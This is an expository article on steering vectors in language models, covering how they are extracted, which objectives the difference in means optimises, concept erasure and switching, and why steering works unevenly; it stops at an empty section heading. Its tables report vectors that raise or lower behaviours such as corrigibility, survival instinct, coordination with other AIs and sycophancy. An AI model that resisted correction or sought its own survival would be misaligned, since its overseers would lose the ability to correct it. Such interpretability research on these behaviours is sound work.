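# Optimality and structure of steering vectors in language models

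## What a steering vector is and how one is extracted

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. The aim may be to make its replies more polite, more truthful or less formal, or to make them keep returning to the subject of weddings. The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the prompt stay the same. For this reason, *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes steering as a way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. Steering takes little compute, and it can be undone by no longer adding the vector.

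Steering vectors are also appealing because they may reveal how a model works internally. If adding a vector makes a model's prose informal, the model may use that same vector when it writes informally without steering, but this is much harder to show than the effect itself.

### The residual stream and the steering operation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Most current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of a residual stream, which is a running vector for each token. The stream starts as a fixed vector for the token, and each layer reads the current vector and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting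 vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention heads in each layer carry information from one token's stream to another's. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

These vectors are long. They have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The list of numbers at a given layer and token is an activation, written h. Because layers communicate by addition, whatever enters the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Steering relies on this:

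h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, and the steering strength α sets how much of it to add. The later layers use h′ in place of h. A negative α shifts h in the opposite direction.

The equation does not specify where to add the vector or how strongly. Researchers usually choose the layer by trying them all. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tested a "weddings" vector this way in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The vector had an effect even at the first layer, and the effect grew up to layer 6 and then weakened. At the best layer, more than 90% of continuations contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without steering. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found the strongest effects around layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat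 model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the 13-billion-parameter one. Turner and colleagues added their vectors at only a few token positions, while Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every token after the user's prompt.

A steering vector needs enough strength to have an effect, but too much ruins the text. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered Mistral 7B toward Italian in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. At a strength of 1, the model answered a question about deserts in good Italian, but at a strength of 4 it produced nonsense made of Italian words. Values of the strength α cannot be compared directly between papers, because α multiplies vectors of very different lengths. A multiplier of 2 can be strong for a raw difference of activations, while a vector scaled to length one may need a multiplier of 100.

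### Four recipes for the vector

An intervention's form is the kind of change it makes (here, adding one fixed vector), and its estimator is the procedure that picks the vector. Four estimators that appeared between June and December 2023 are still common reference points.

Activation Addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs a single contrast pair, meaning two texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. The experimenter takes a prompt p⁺ with the property and a prompt p⁻ without it, pads them to the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer. Then

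v = h(p⁺) − h(p⁻)

The experimenter then runs the model on the user's prompt and adds the scaled difference at that layer. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" changed one model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The method requires two extra runs of the model and no training. Its weakness is that the vector also includes any other differences between the two prompts.

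Contrastive Activation Addition, from Panickssery and colleagues, averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question printed twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the answer that does not. The experimenter records the activation at that final letter, subtracts within each pair, and takes the mean over all N pairs:

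v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

For matched pairs, this equals the difference in means, which is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it. The subtraction removes most of what the two prompts in a pair share. For example, one question in the dataset for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) asks the model whether it would consent to speaking in more slang. Both copies mention slang, so its effect largely cancels, and what remains relates to consenting. The answer letters "A" and "B" also affect the activations, and this effect cancels only if each letter is the desired answer about equally often. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

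The third recipe replaces the average with a principal component, the direction along which a cloud of points varies most. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, compute differences between paired activations and keep the first component:

v = PC₁{±(h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)}

A principal component has no natural sign or length, so the experimenter must separately work out which direction along it means "more honest" and how far to push. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, use a toy case to show how this method can give a different result from averaging the differences. Suppose every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one constant vector v\*. The mean of the differences is then exactly v\*, but the differences have no first principal component because they are all identical. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and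 colleagues flip the sign of every other difference before the analysis (the ± in the formula). This places the points at v\* and −v\*, so the first principal component recovers the right line. Im and Li's version omits the flip, but their more general point still holds that the largest variation among the differences may have little to do with the behaviour.

Probe weights are the last of the four. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, in this case

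p(true) = sigmoid(θ · h)

where θ is a list of learned weights and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained such probes to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. They worked on the outputs of individual attention heads, with one probe per head; the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each along its θ, in units of the standard deviation of activations in that direction. Adding θ amounts to one step of gradient ascent on the probe's verdict. It is certain to make the activation look truer to the probe, and leaves open what the model will write.

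Li and colleagues measured the gap on LLaMA-7B, using the best strength for each kind of direction. Their score multiplies the truthfulness of the answers by their informativeness, so a model cannot score well by declining to answer.

| Direction added | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 |
| Difference in means | 42.3 |

The interventions differed only in the estimator. The probe direction produced about a third of the gain, even though it came from a classifier that separated true from false quite well.

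*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical reason not to treat a difference in means and a probe's weights as interchangeable. A difference in means is a displacement, while a probe's weights are a rule for taking a measurement. If we rescale the activations so that one coordinate is ten times larger, the displacement's entry there grows tenfold, but the probe's weight must shrink tenfold to give the same reading. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but converting one into the other takes an extra assumption about how to measure angles and distances.

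A steering vector can also be gradient-trained, which means adjusting the entries of v directly to lower a loss on the model's outputs while the weights stay fixed. Another option is to choose a direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

### Why extraction looks like discovery

All of these procedures return a vector for any input. Any two sets of text have a difference in mean activations, even if the texts were divided at random. Treating the vector as something found in the model requires a further assumption, usually the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space.

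The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013, researchers noticed that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. It also describes a three-part version from Park and colleagues, which applies to pairs that differ in exactly one concept. In this version, the differences between such pairs lie in a common subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable choice of geometry unifies the three parts.

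If that holds for informality, the model has one direction for it. Each contrast pair gives a noisy estimate of that direction, and averaging over more pairs brings the estimate closer to the truth. Panickssery and colleagues describe their method in these terms, writing that they "isolate the direction in the model's latent space corresponding to the target behavior". *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the common justification for most steering methods. Papers often assume it more than they test it. Lee and colleagues counted two papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that a substantial fraction of the literature invokes it to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors. The result from Park and colleagues covers only a model's final layer, whereas steering tends to work best in earlier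 layers. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only approximately linear structure that is stable enough to intervene on, and that some concepts may not be represented linearly at all.

### Five claims about one vector

Suppose a team wants a chatbot to write less formally. It extracts a vector and adds it to the model's activations, and the replies become less formal. The team's claim that "we found the informality direction" could then mean any of five things, and evidence for the first may not support the other four.

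In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) built a steering vector for slang. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences in which the same word appears literally and as slang, such as "fire" for a blaze and "fire" for an excellent film. They ran these through the model Gemma-2-9B-IT and used an SAE with 131,072 directions to find directions that were active more often on slang. Ten directions at layer 20 ranked in the top hundred for all three languages. The steering vector is the average of those ten, scaled to length one. Given the opening "Yo, that party was...", the model continued "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" when steered toward formality, and "LIT last night!" when steered toward slang.

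Good evidence supports the claim that some vector changes the behaviour (the existence claim). Formality fell as α rose in all nine languages tested, including six that were not used to extract the vector. In those six, the average formality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.548 at the lowest α to 0.245 at the highest. Vectors built from random SAE directions did not reproduce the effect. Another language model scored the formality, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.62), so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

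Calling the vector the best one is an optimality claim, which means little without specifying the score and the vectors it is compared with. A vector chosen only to maximise informality may ruin fluency; in this experiment, the text deteriorated sharply once α passed 100. The layer-20 vector is also not obviously the best, since a similar vector at layer 9 gave somewhat stronger correlations in the three source languages. Im and Li prove that the difference in means is optimal with respect to a distance between activations, not the formality of replies.

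A steering vector may not be unique, because several could work equally well. A vector is identifiable if the available observations distinguish it, up to scale, from all others. Kialy and colleagues also built vectors from SAE directions that ranked highly in exactly two of the languages, and these vectors lowered formality in the third. None of those directions is in the set of ten, but they might still point roughly the same way. The result therefore doesn't settle whether only one vector works, but it is a reason not to assume so.

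A further claim is that the model itself relies on this direction when it chooses a register without steering. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, treats steering as the test of use because probes often find directions with no causal role. If steering changes the output, the direction is not inert, but the added vector could still produce slang through a mechanism that ordinary text never triggers. Zou and colleagues sort the possible evidence into correlation, manipulation (which includes steering), termination (removing the activity to see what fails) and recovery (restoring it to see what returns). A termination test for informality would delete the direction and check whether the model still answers slang with slang.

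The last claim, about structure, is that the vector has meaningful parts. An informal reply may be shorter and warmer than a formal one, with more slang and looser grammar, and ideally each of these differences would have its own component. The ten-direction vector is built from ten parts. About half of them favour recognisably informal words such as "dudes", "vibes" and "swag", and the rest favour words with no clear theme. But any vector can be written as a sum of ten others in infinitely many ways, so a label such as "warmth" is justified only if adding that part alone makes replies warmer without changing the grammar. Even the whole vector is hard to label precisely, because slang and literal uses of a word also differ in topic and feeling. Kialy and colleagues therefore describe their directions as strongly associated with informal register, without claiming that they represent register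 alone.

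## What difference in means optimises

Whether a steering vector is optimal depends on how it is scored. A score might measure how close the vector brings unwanted activations to wanted ones, how much it changes the output for its length, or whether it ever pushes the model in the wrong direction. Several theorems show that the difference in means is the best vector, each for a different score. The proofs are sound, but none of the scores measures the text the model writes, and a vector that is best on one can do badly on another.

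### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that activations have only two entries. The first tracks informality, and the output we want to steer depends on it alone. The second tracks a nuisance, meaning a difference between the example texts that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Perhaps the informal texts are mostly about parties and the formal ones mostly about tax. The difference in means is

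δ = (1, 2)

so the two sets of texts differ twice as much in topic as in informality. Activations also vary within each set, with variance 1 in the first entry, variance 4 in the second and no correlation between them. In matrix form, the within-class covariance is Σ = diag(1, 4).

The output's gradient, the direction in which a small step changes it fastest, is g = (1, 0). Adding a vector v changes the output by g · v. To compare directions fairly, we divide by the length of v:

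effect per unit length = (g · v) / ‖v‖

For the difference in means, this is 1/√5, or 0.447. Another candidate is the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936 to tell two groups apart. It maximises the gap between the group averages relative to the spread within the groups. Here it equals (1, 0.5), because the second entry of δ is divided by 4.

| Direction | Vector | Effect per unit length | Topic shift per unit of effect |
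|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 2) | 0.447 | 2 |
| Fisher discriminant | (1, 0.5) | 0.894 | 0.5 |
| Output gradient | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

A higher steering strength makes up for a low effect per unit length. But as the last column shows, making the output one unit more informal with the difference in means also moves the topic coordinate by two units. This is harmless in the toy model because the output doesn't depend on topic, but a real model may well use that coordinate for something else.

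### The smallest squared distance

The theorem that Im and Li prove concerns the average squared distance between each positive activation and its negative partner after steering:

L(v) = E ‖h⁺ − (h⁻ + v)‖²

The average of h⁺ − h⁻ minimises L for the same reason that the mean of a list of numbers minimises the average squared distance from them. The theorem requires only finite averages, so it holds for any set of pairs, however badly chosen. In the example, (1, 2) minimises L. The vector (1, 0) has the same effect on the output, but its L is higher by 4 because it does not reproduce the difference in topic.

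*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the same vector by finding the smallest edit. It considers affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and then add a vector, and applies them only to activations with the unwanted concept. The map must bring the average of those activations to the average of the wanted ones with the least expected squared change. The best such map only adds the difference in means. If the covariances must match as well, the best map also needs a matrix. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) makes a similar point using optimal transport, which looks for the smallest overall change that turns one distribution into another. For two Gaussian distributions, adding a constant vector is the smallest change only when both have the same covariance.

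Im and Li also explain why a principal component or a classifier's weights may not minimise L. A principal component follows the largest variation, which, again, may not match the behaviour. Training a classifier from zero first moves its weights roughly along the difference in means, but later steps can change their direction, and the resulting vector may have the wrong length.

They then compared the recipes on Llama 2 7B Chat, extracting and adding every vector at layer 13. They used separate validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each recipe. The table gives the average probability (%) of the answer that shows the behaviour on two-option questions. "One-boxing" is a choice in a decision theory puzzle.

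| Behaviour | Difference in means | Principal component of differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 69 | 47 | 42 |
| Corrigibility | 86 | 64 | 79 |
| One-boxing | 65 | 51 | 54 |
| Refusal | 88 | 64 | 79 |
| Self-awareness | 65 | 36 | 40 |
| Survival instinct | 62 | 55 | 43 |
| Wealth seeking | 64 | 54 | 56 |

The difference in means performed best on all seven behaviours, and did so again when Im and Li subtracted the vectors to suppress each behaviour.

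This is good evidence for difference in means as people use it, but weaker evidence about directions, because the vectors also differed in length. Im and Li scaled the principal component to length one and multiplied it by at most 3, while the difference in means kept its natural length. On refusal, the principal component gave 64.5% when added and 63.0% when subtracted, so it hardly changed the model's behaviour either way. It may have pointed in the wrong direction, as Im and Li's plots for corrigibility suggest, or been too short. Testing much larger multipliers would help to distinguish these explanations.

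The ranking also changed when the model wrote free text. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings after adding each vector with those after subtracting it. The difference in means produced the largest gap on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three. For corrigibility, the classifier's gap was 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the difference in means. The theorem cannot explain this reversal, since L contains only activations.

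Another result follows more directly from the objective L, which measures a vector's effect on negative activations but not on activations that are already positive. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the desired answer, adding the difference in means lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by 7 points for one-boxing and 53 for survival instinct. The classifier's vector raised it for every behaviour, by between 1 and 12 points. The difference in means did better overall only because it gained so much on the other questions.

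### The worst case over unknown predictors

Nora Belrose gave the difference in means a quite different justification in 2023, in a post for the research group EleutherAI. Imagine a team that wants to steer a model toward truth and has a set of statements labelled true or false. Some labels may be wrong. The model may also rely on a related concept, such as what most people believe. Belrose supposes that the model's own concept, whatever it is, can be computed from the activation by a linear predictor:

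η(h) = β · h + c

If the team knew β, it could steer along β, since that direction changes η the most for a vector of a given length. The theorem covers the case where β is unknown. It requires only that η be admissible, meaning that its expected loss on the team's labels is lower than that of the best constant guess. The loss must be convex and never rise as the prediction moves toward the correct label. Most standard classifier losses, including cross-entropy, meet these conditions.

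Under these conditions, the best unit vector u in the worst case is the difference in means, scaled to length one:

δ/‖δ‖ maximises, over unit vectors u, the infimum of β · u over all admissible predictors

The proof first shows that β · δ > 0 for every admissible β. If β · δ ≤ 0, the predictor's average output on positive examples is no higher than on negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each output with its class average cannot raise the expected loss. Since the two averages are equal or in the wrong order, replacing both with the overall average cannot raise it either. The resulting predictor is constant, so the original did no better than a constant, which contradicts its admissibility.

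Belrose also proves the converse, that any β with β · δ > 0 is admissible after suitable rescaling and choice of c. So the unknown β could point anywhere in the half of the space on δ's side. Only δ's direction has a positive dot product with every vector in that half, so moving along any other direction would shift some admissible predictor the wrong way.

The two-coordinate example illustrates this protection. Suppose the model's concept corresponds to β = (−1, 1) instead of (1, 0). This β is allowed because its product with δ is 1. Adding (1, 0) then changes the prediction by −1, and adding the Fisher vector (1, 0.5) changes it by −0.5. Only the difference in means, which had the lowest score in the earlier table, increases the prediction as intended, by 1.

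However, the theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect, not a minimum size. An admissible β can be almost perpendicular to δ, and steering with the difference in means then has almost no effect. Belrose's theorem is best read as a safeguard against steering in the wrong direction, which is valuable when we know little about the model.

We usually know more about the model than Belrose's worst case assumes. Anyone who can add a vector to a model's activations can usually also differentiate the model's output with respect to them, and so estimate how the output responds to each direction. These estimates would rule out many of the predictors in the worst case. But a gradient describes only small changes, so how far to trust the guarantee over a measured gradient depends on how well the gradient predicts the effect of a large change.

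The theorem also covers only the linear predictor. The layers after the edit are nonlinear, and the assumptions don't ensure that a higher η leads to more truthful or fluent text. The objective doesn't penalise side effects, whereas others do, such as the one in *FishBack* (2026), which penalises a vector according to how much it disturbs the output. The result also applies to only one binary concept at a time. A vector that is safe for truth may have any effect on politeness, and the theorem provides no rule for combining a truth vector with a politeness vector.

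### Edits that erase or switch a concept

The difference in means appears again when the aim is to remove a concept. LEACE, a method from Belrose and colleagues, edits activations so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than a constant guess. This is equivalent to making the covariance between the activations and the concept's label zero. For a binary concept, the two classes must then have the same mean.

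A second post from EleutherAI derives the smallest edit that achieves this when the label of every activation is known. The method, Oracle LEACE, uses the formula

h′ = h + (p − z)δ

where z is the label, 1 or 0, and p is the share of examples labelled 1. If the classes are of equal size, each negative activation gains half of δ and each positive one loses half, so that the two averages meet in the middle. The overall average stays where it was. So does the variation within each class, because every member of a class moves by the same amount.

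The same formula is optimal however we weight the coordinates when measuring the size of the edit. An eraser has to remove the topic part of δ, which a steering vector should ignore. If the classes still differed by (0, 2), a linear classifier could recover the label from topic alone.

A serious limitation of Oracle LEACE is that its edit depends on the label. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore suggests using the method on models with frozen weights. The method also needs labels, which are usually unavailable while a model is generating text.

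Ordinary LEACE needs no labels once it has been fitted, because it applies one affine map to every activation. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, relate this map to a common form of steering that subtracts an activation's component along the steering vector. They prove that the common form is the smallest edit giving zero covariance when the activations are standardised, with an average of zero and a covariance equal to the identity matrix. Without that condition, the optimal map for one binary concept works out as

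h′ = h − δ · [w · (h − μ)] / (w · δ), with w = C⁻¹δ

where μ is the average and C the covariance of all the activations together. The vector w points in the same direction as the Fisher discriminant. The map uses w to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, and then moves the activation along δ to remove it. This matches the argument by Yao and colleagues that a displacement and a rule for measurement are different kinds of object. Fisher and the difference in means need not be rivals here, since the best eraser uses both.

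Gaintseva and colleagues go on to the task of switching one concept for another, such as horses for motorcycles. One approach, LEACE-Switch, makes the smallest change that reverses the sign of the covariance with the label. Because this is a symmetric swap, it also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer uses a different constraint:

Cov(h′, z₁) = Cov(h, z₂)

where z₁ marks examples of the source concept and z₂ marks examples of the target. After the edit, activations must vary with "horse" as they used to vary with "motorcycle". MidSteer is the affine map that meets this condition with the least expected squared change, and it keeps the overall average fixed. In the image generator SDXL, all three methods turned horses into motorcycles. But when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, ordinary steering and LEACE-Switch lowered the motorcycle score from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer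 left it at 70.7.

For language, the same team switched toxicity to helpfulness in Llama 2 7B Chat. These are the results at the highest strength in their main comparison:

| Method | Toxicity (lower is better) | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts preserved (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
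| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

Ordinary steering did damage without reducing toxicity. The methods all used a nominal strength of 5, but their scales differ, since a full switch takes a strength of 2 with ordinary steering and 1 with MidSteer. More importantly, none of these edits adds one fixed vector. Each moves an activation by an amount that depends on the activation, so MidSteer's advantage is weak evidence about which fixed vector is best.

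### Nuisance differences in trained networks

In the two-coordinate example, the Fisher discriminant beat the difference in means because the topic coordinate happened to be noisy. Fisher's formula does not take the output into account. If the topic variance were 1 instead of 4, the two directions would be identical. If it were 0.25, the Fisher vector would be (1, 8), and its effect per unit length would fall to 0.124, compared with 0.447 for the difference in means. Fisher helps only if the noisy directions are the ones that don't affect the output. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also describes conditions under which the two directions nearly coincide, so the choice between them hardly matters.

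The nuisance problem is easy to reproduce in a language model. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores replies from 0 to 2 on concept, relevance and fluency together. They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their baseline vector, the average for the target concept minus the average over all concepts, is closely related to the difference in means.

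With the skewed data, the baseline's score fell 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The baseline vector's cosine similarity with the planted topic direction was 0.849 (1 means the vectors point the same way), compared with 0.894 in the two-coordinate example. When the researchers subtracted the known topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, which closely links the loss to the nuisance.

In practice, the topic direction is unknown. Xenos and colleagues propose a method that finds directions along which the target concept's activations vary widely while those of other concepts do not, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along them. Without any topic labels, the method scored 0.543 on the skewed data, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.071 with the topic direction. The method needs other concepts for comparison, because it can discount a nuisance direction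 only if those concepts also vary along it.

Evidence for the Fisher discriminant in language models is more modest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, use it to steer models toward correct chains of reasoning. When they replaced it with the difference in means in Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy fell on all five benchmarks, including from 82.9% to 81.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 74.8% to 72.6% on the harder MATH500. These are small drops in one model. The replacement also changed two things at once, because their system uses the Fisher discriminant both as the steering direction and as the measurement that sets the steering strength.

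The clearest direct comparison of these criteria comes from particle physics. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, 2026) steered ShellFlow, a network with about 3 million parameters that generates simulated particle collisions. The goal was to change the mass of the Z boson, which appears as a peak in the spectrum of muon pairs, without changing the rest of the spectrum. ShellFlow is not a language model, but its outputs are physical quantities, so the researchers could measure side effects exactly.

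Each vector was computed from the output's gradients instead of from activations, and the strengths were chosen to move the peak by similar amounts. At the stronger setting, the difference in means changed the lower part of the spectrum by 36% on average and the Fisher vector by 72%. A third criterion, named after Fukunaga and Koontz, changed it by 11%. It favours directions to which Z-boson events respond strongly and all other events weakly, whether the response is positive or negative. The Fisher criterion did worst because it limits only how much the other events' responses differ from one another, so the rest of the spectrum could shift as a whole.

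## Why extracted vectors work unevenly

A method that extracts a good vector for one behaviour may extract a useless one for another, even with the same model, layer and number of examples. A vector's effect also varies between inputs, so one that works on average can still push many answers the wrong way. Possible causes include noisy data and behaviours that have no single direction, and each cause needs a different fix.

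### One recipe on forty behaviours

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 40 datasets of two-option questions, mostly about a model's personality, opinions and goals. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they measured

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁻ is the other answer, and a logit is the model's score for a token before it turns scores into probabilities. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, plotted m against it and fitted a straight line. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended.

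The slopes varied widely between datasets and between questions in the same dataset. On several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable, meaning their slope was negative. An irrelevant vector would also push about half of all answers the wrong way, so this figure alone doesn't show that the vectors backfired. But on some datasets the slopes formed two clusters, one of them negative, which suggests that the vector had real and opposite effects on different questions.

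Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that "A" and "B" were the desired answer equally often, as were "Yes" and "No", but this didn't make the model equally easy to steer toward each answer. The vector for corrigibility worked better when the desired answer was B, and the one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Whether the desired answer was A or B, or Yes or No, explained a large part of the variation between questions on some datasets, while on others most of it remained unexplained.

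Datasets that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard in the other, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the behaviour or its data. Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked without the instructions usually still worked with them, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is an awkward limitation, since people often steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

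### Two predictors of reliability

Better extraction prompts might help. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. They used seven types of prompt, each with a different combination of one or more of three elements: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in. They extracted each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

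All seven prompt types shifted the average answer in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. Depending on the type, answers to between 29% and 43% of test questions shifted the wrong way. The range across datasets was wider, from 3% to 50%. Prompt type had a large effect on a vector's direction but little effect on its success. Vectors extracted for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, yet a dataset that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the others.

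Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, examines two properties of the training activations that predict success. Let Δᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ be the difference for one contrast pair, and let v be the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between them:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ (Δᵢ · v) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

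It equals 1 if all the differences point the same way, and is close to 0 if they are widely scattered. The other predictor is the discriminability index, which measures how well v separates the two classes:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class averages of the activations projected onto v, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the class variances. Across the 36 datasets, both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with steerability, the average effect, and the share of questions that moved the wrong way. Datasets with more agreement or better separation tended to have larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

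Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which leaves a short vector. The individual differences were about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length R, the agreement would be exactly ‖v‖/R, so these ratios correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 and below 0.25. They also mean that a strength of 1 gives a smaller push on the datasets with low agreement. The vector's length may therefore explain some of the link between agreement and effect size, but length alone is less likely to explain why so many answers moved the wrong way.

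Raising the agreement between the differences did not make steering more reliable. Agreement seemed to be very high when the prompts contained instructions and no filled-in answer, since ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as the full set for most datasets. But every positive prompt for a behaviour contained the same instruction, so the agreement may have reflected the instruction more than the behaviour. Braun also notes that the test questions had the same format as the simplest filled-in prompts, which may have put the other prompt types at a disadvantage.

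Similarly, d′ is useful for comparing behaviours but can be misleading for choosing between directions. In the earlier two-coordinate example, d′ is 1.21 along the difference in means and only 1 along the output gradient, even though the gradient steers more efficiently.

### Noise in the average

A vector extracted from too few contrast pairs is noisy. Braun compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These similarities are slightly inflated because the small samples came from the same 500 pairs. Still, they suggest that sampling noise contributed little to the failures of vectors extracted from 250 pairs.

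Activations also contain many features unrelated to the behaviour, and averaging may not remove them completely. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to filter them out with an SAE. They find the k SAE directions whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, set the activity of all the others to zero and rebuild the activations. They then extract a vector as usual. Because they add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, the new difference in means is

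v′ = v − Σⱼ (ā⁺ⱼ − ā⁻ⱼ) dⱼ

where the sum covers the discarded directions dⱼ, and ā⁺ⱼ and ā⁻ⱼ are their average activities on positive and negative examples. The method thus removes the terms with the smallest differences in activity. It can't be expected to remove a confound such as topic, which may differ greatly between the two sets and so survive the filter.

Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B with 50 prompts each. They defined the success rate as the share of outputs showing the desired behaviour with steering minus the share without it. Averaged over the six behaviours, their results (%) are:

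| Estimator | No filter | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Probe weights | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.3 |

For the difference in means, the best single setting raised the average by less than four percentage points, or about two prompts out of 50. For probe weights, every setting lowered the average. The gains look larger if we choose the best k for each behaviour. On sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), for example, the success rate for the difference in means rose from 16% to 26%. But with four settings and so few prompts, some improvement is likely by chance. When Zhao and colleagues amplified the discarded directions in a further test, success generally fell. Enough noise can therefore harm a vector, but the test doesn't show that the usual amount does much damage.

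A few unusually large differences can also dominate an average. Scaling every difference to length one before averaging fixes this. It is one of the repairs in GRACE, a workflow that Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* ("rank-1" here means steering with a single vector). GRACE uses measurements of the activations to diagnose why a concept is hard to steer before anyone tries to steer it. Robertson and colleagues tested it on 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the concept and on how coherent it was, and the score was the average of the two ratings.

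In Gemma 3 27B, scaling the differences raised the scores for 12 of the 20 concepts and lowered none by more than a point. The largest gain, 6.54 points, was for a vector that makes the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. A few of the differences for that vector were about ten times longer than the rest. In the other two models, lengths varied less and did not predict whether scaling would help.

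### Confounds in the contrast pairs

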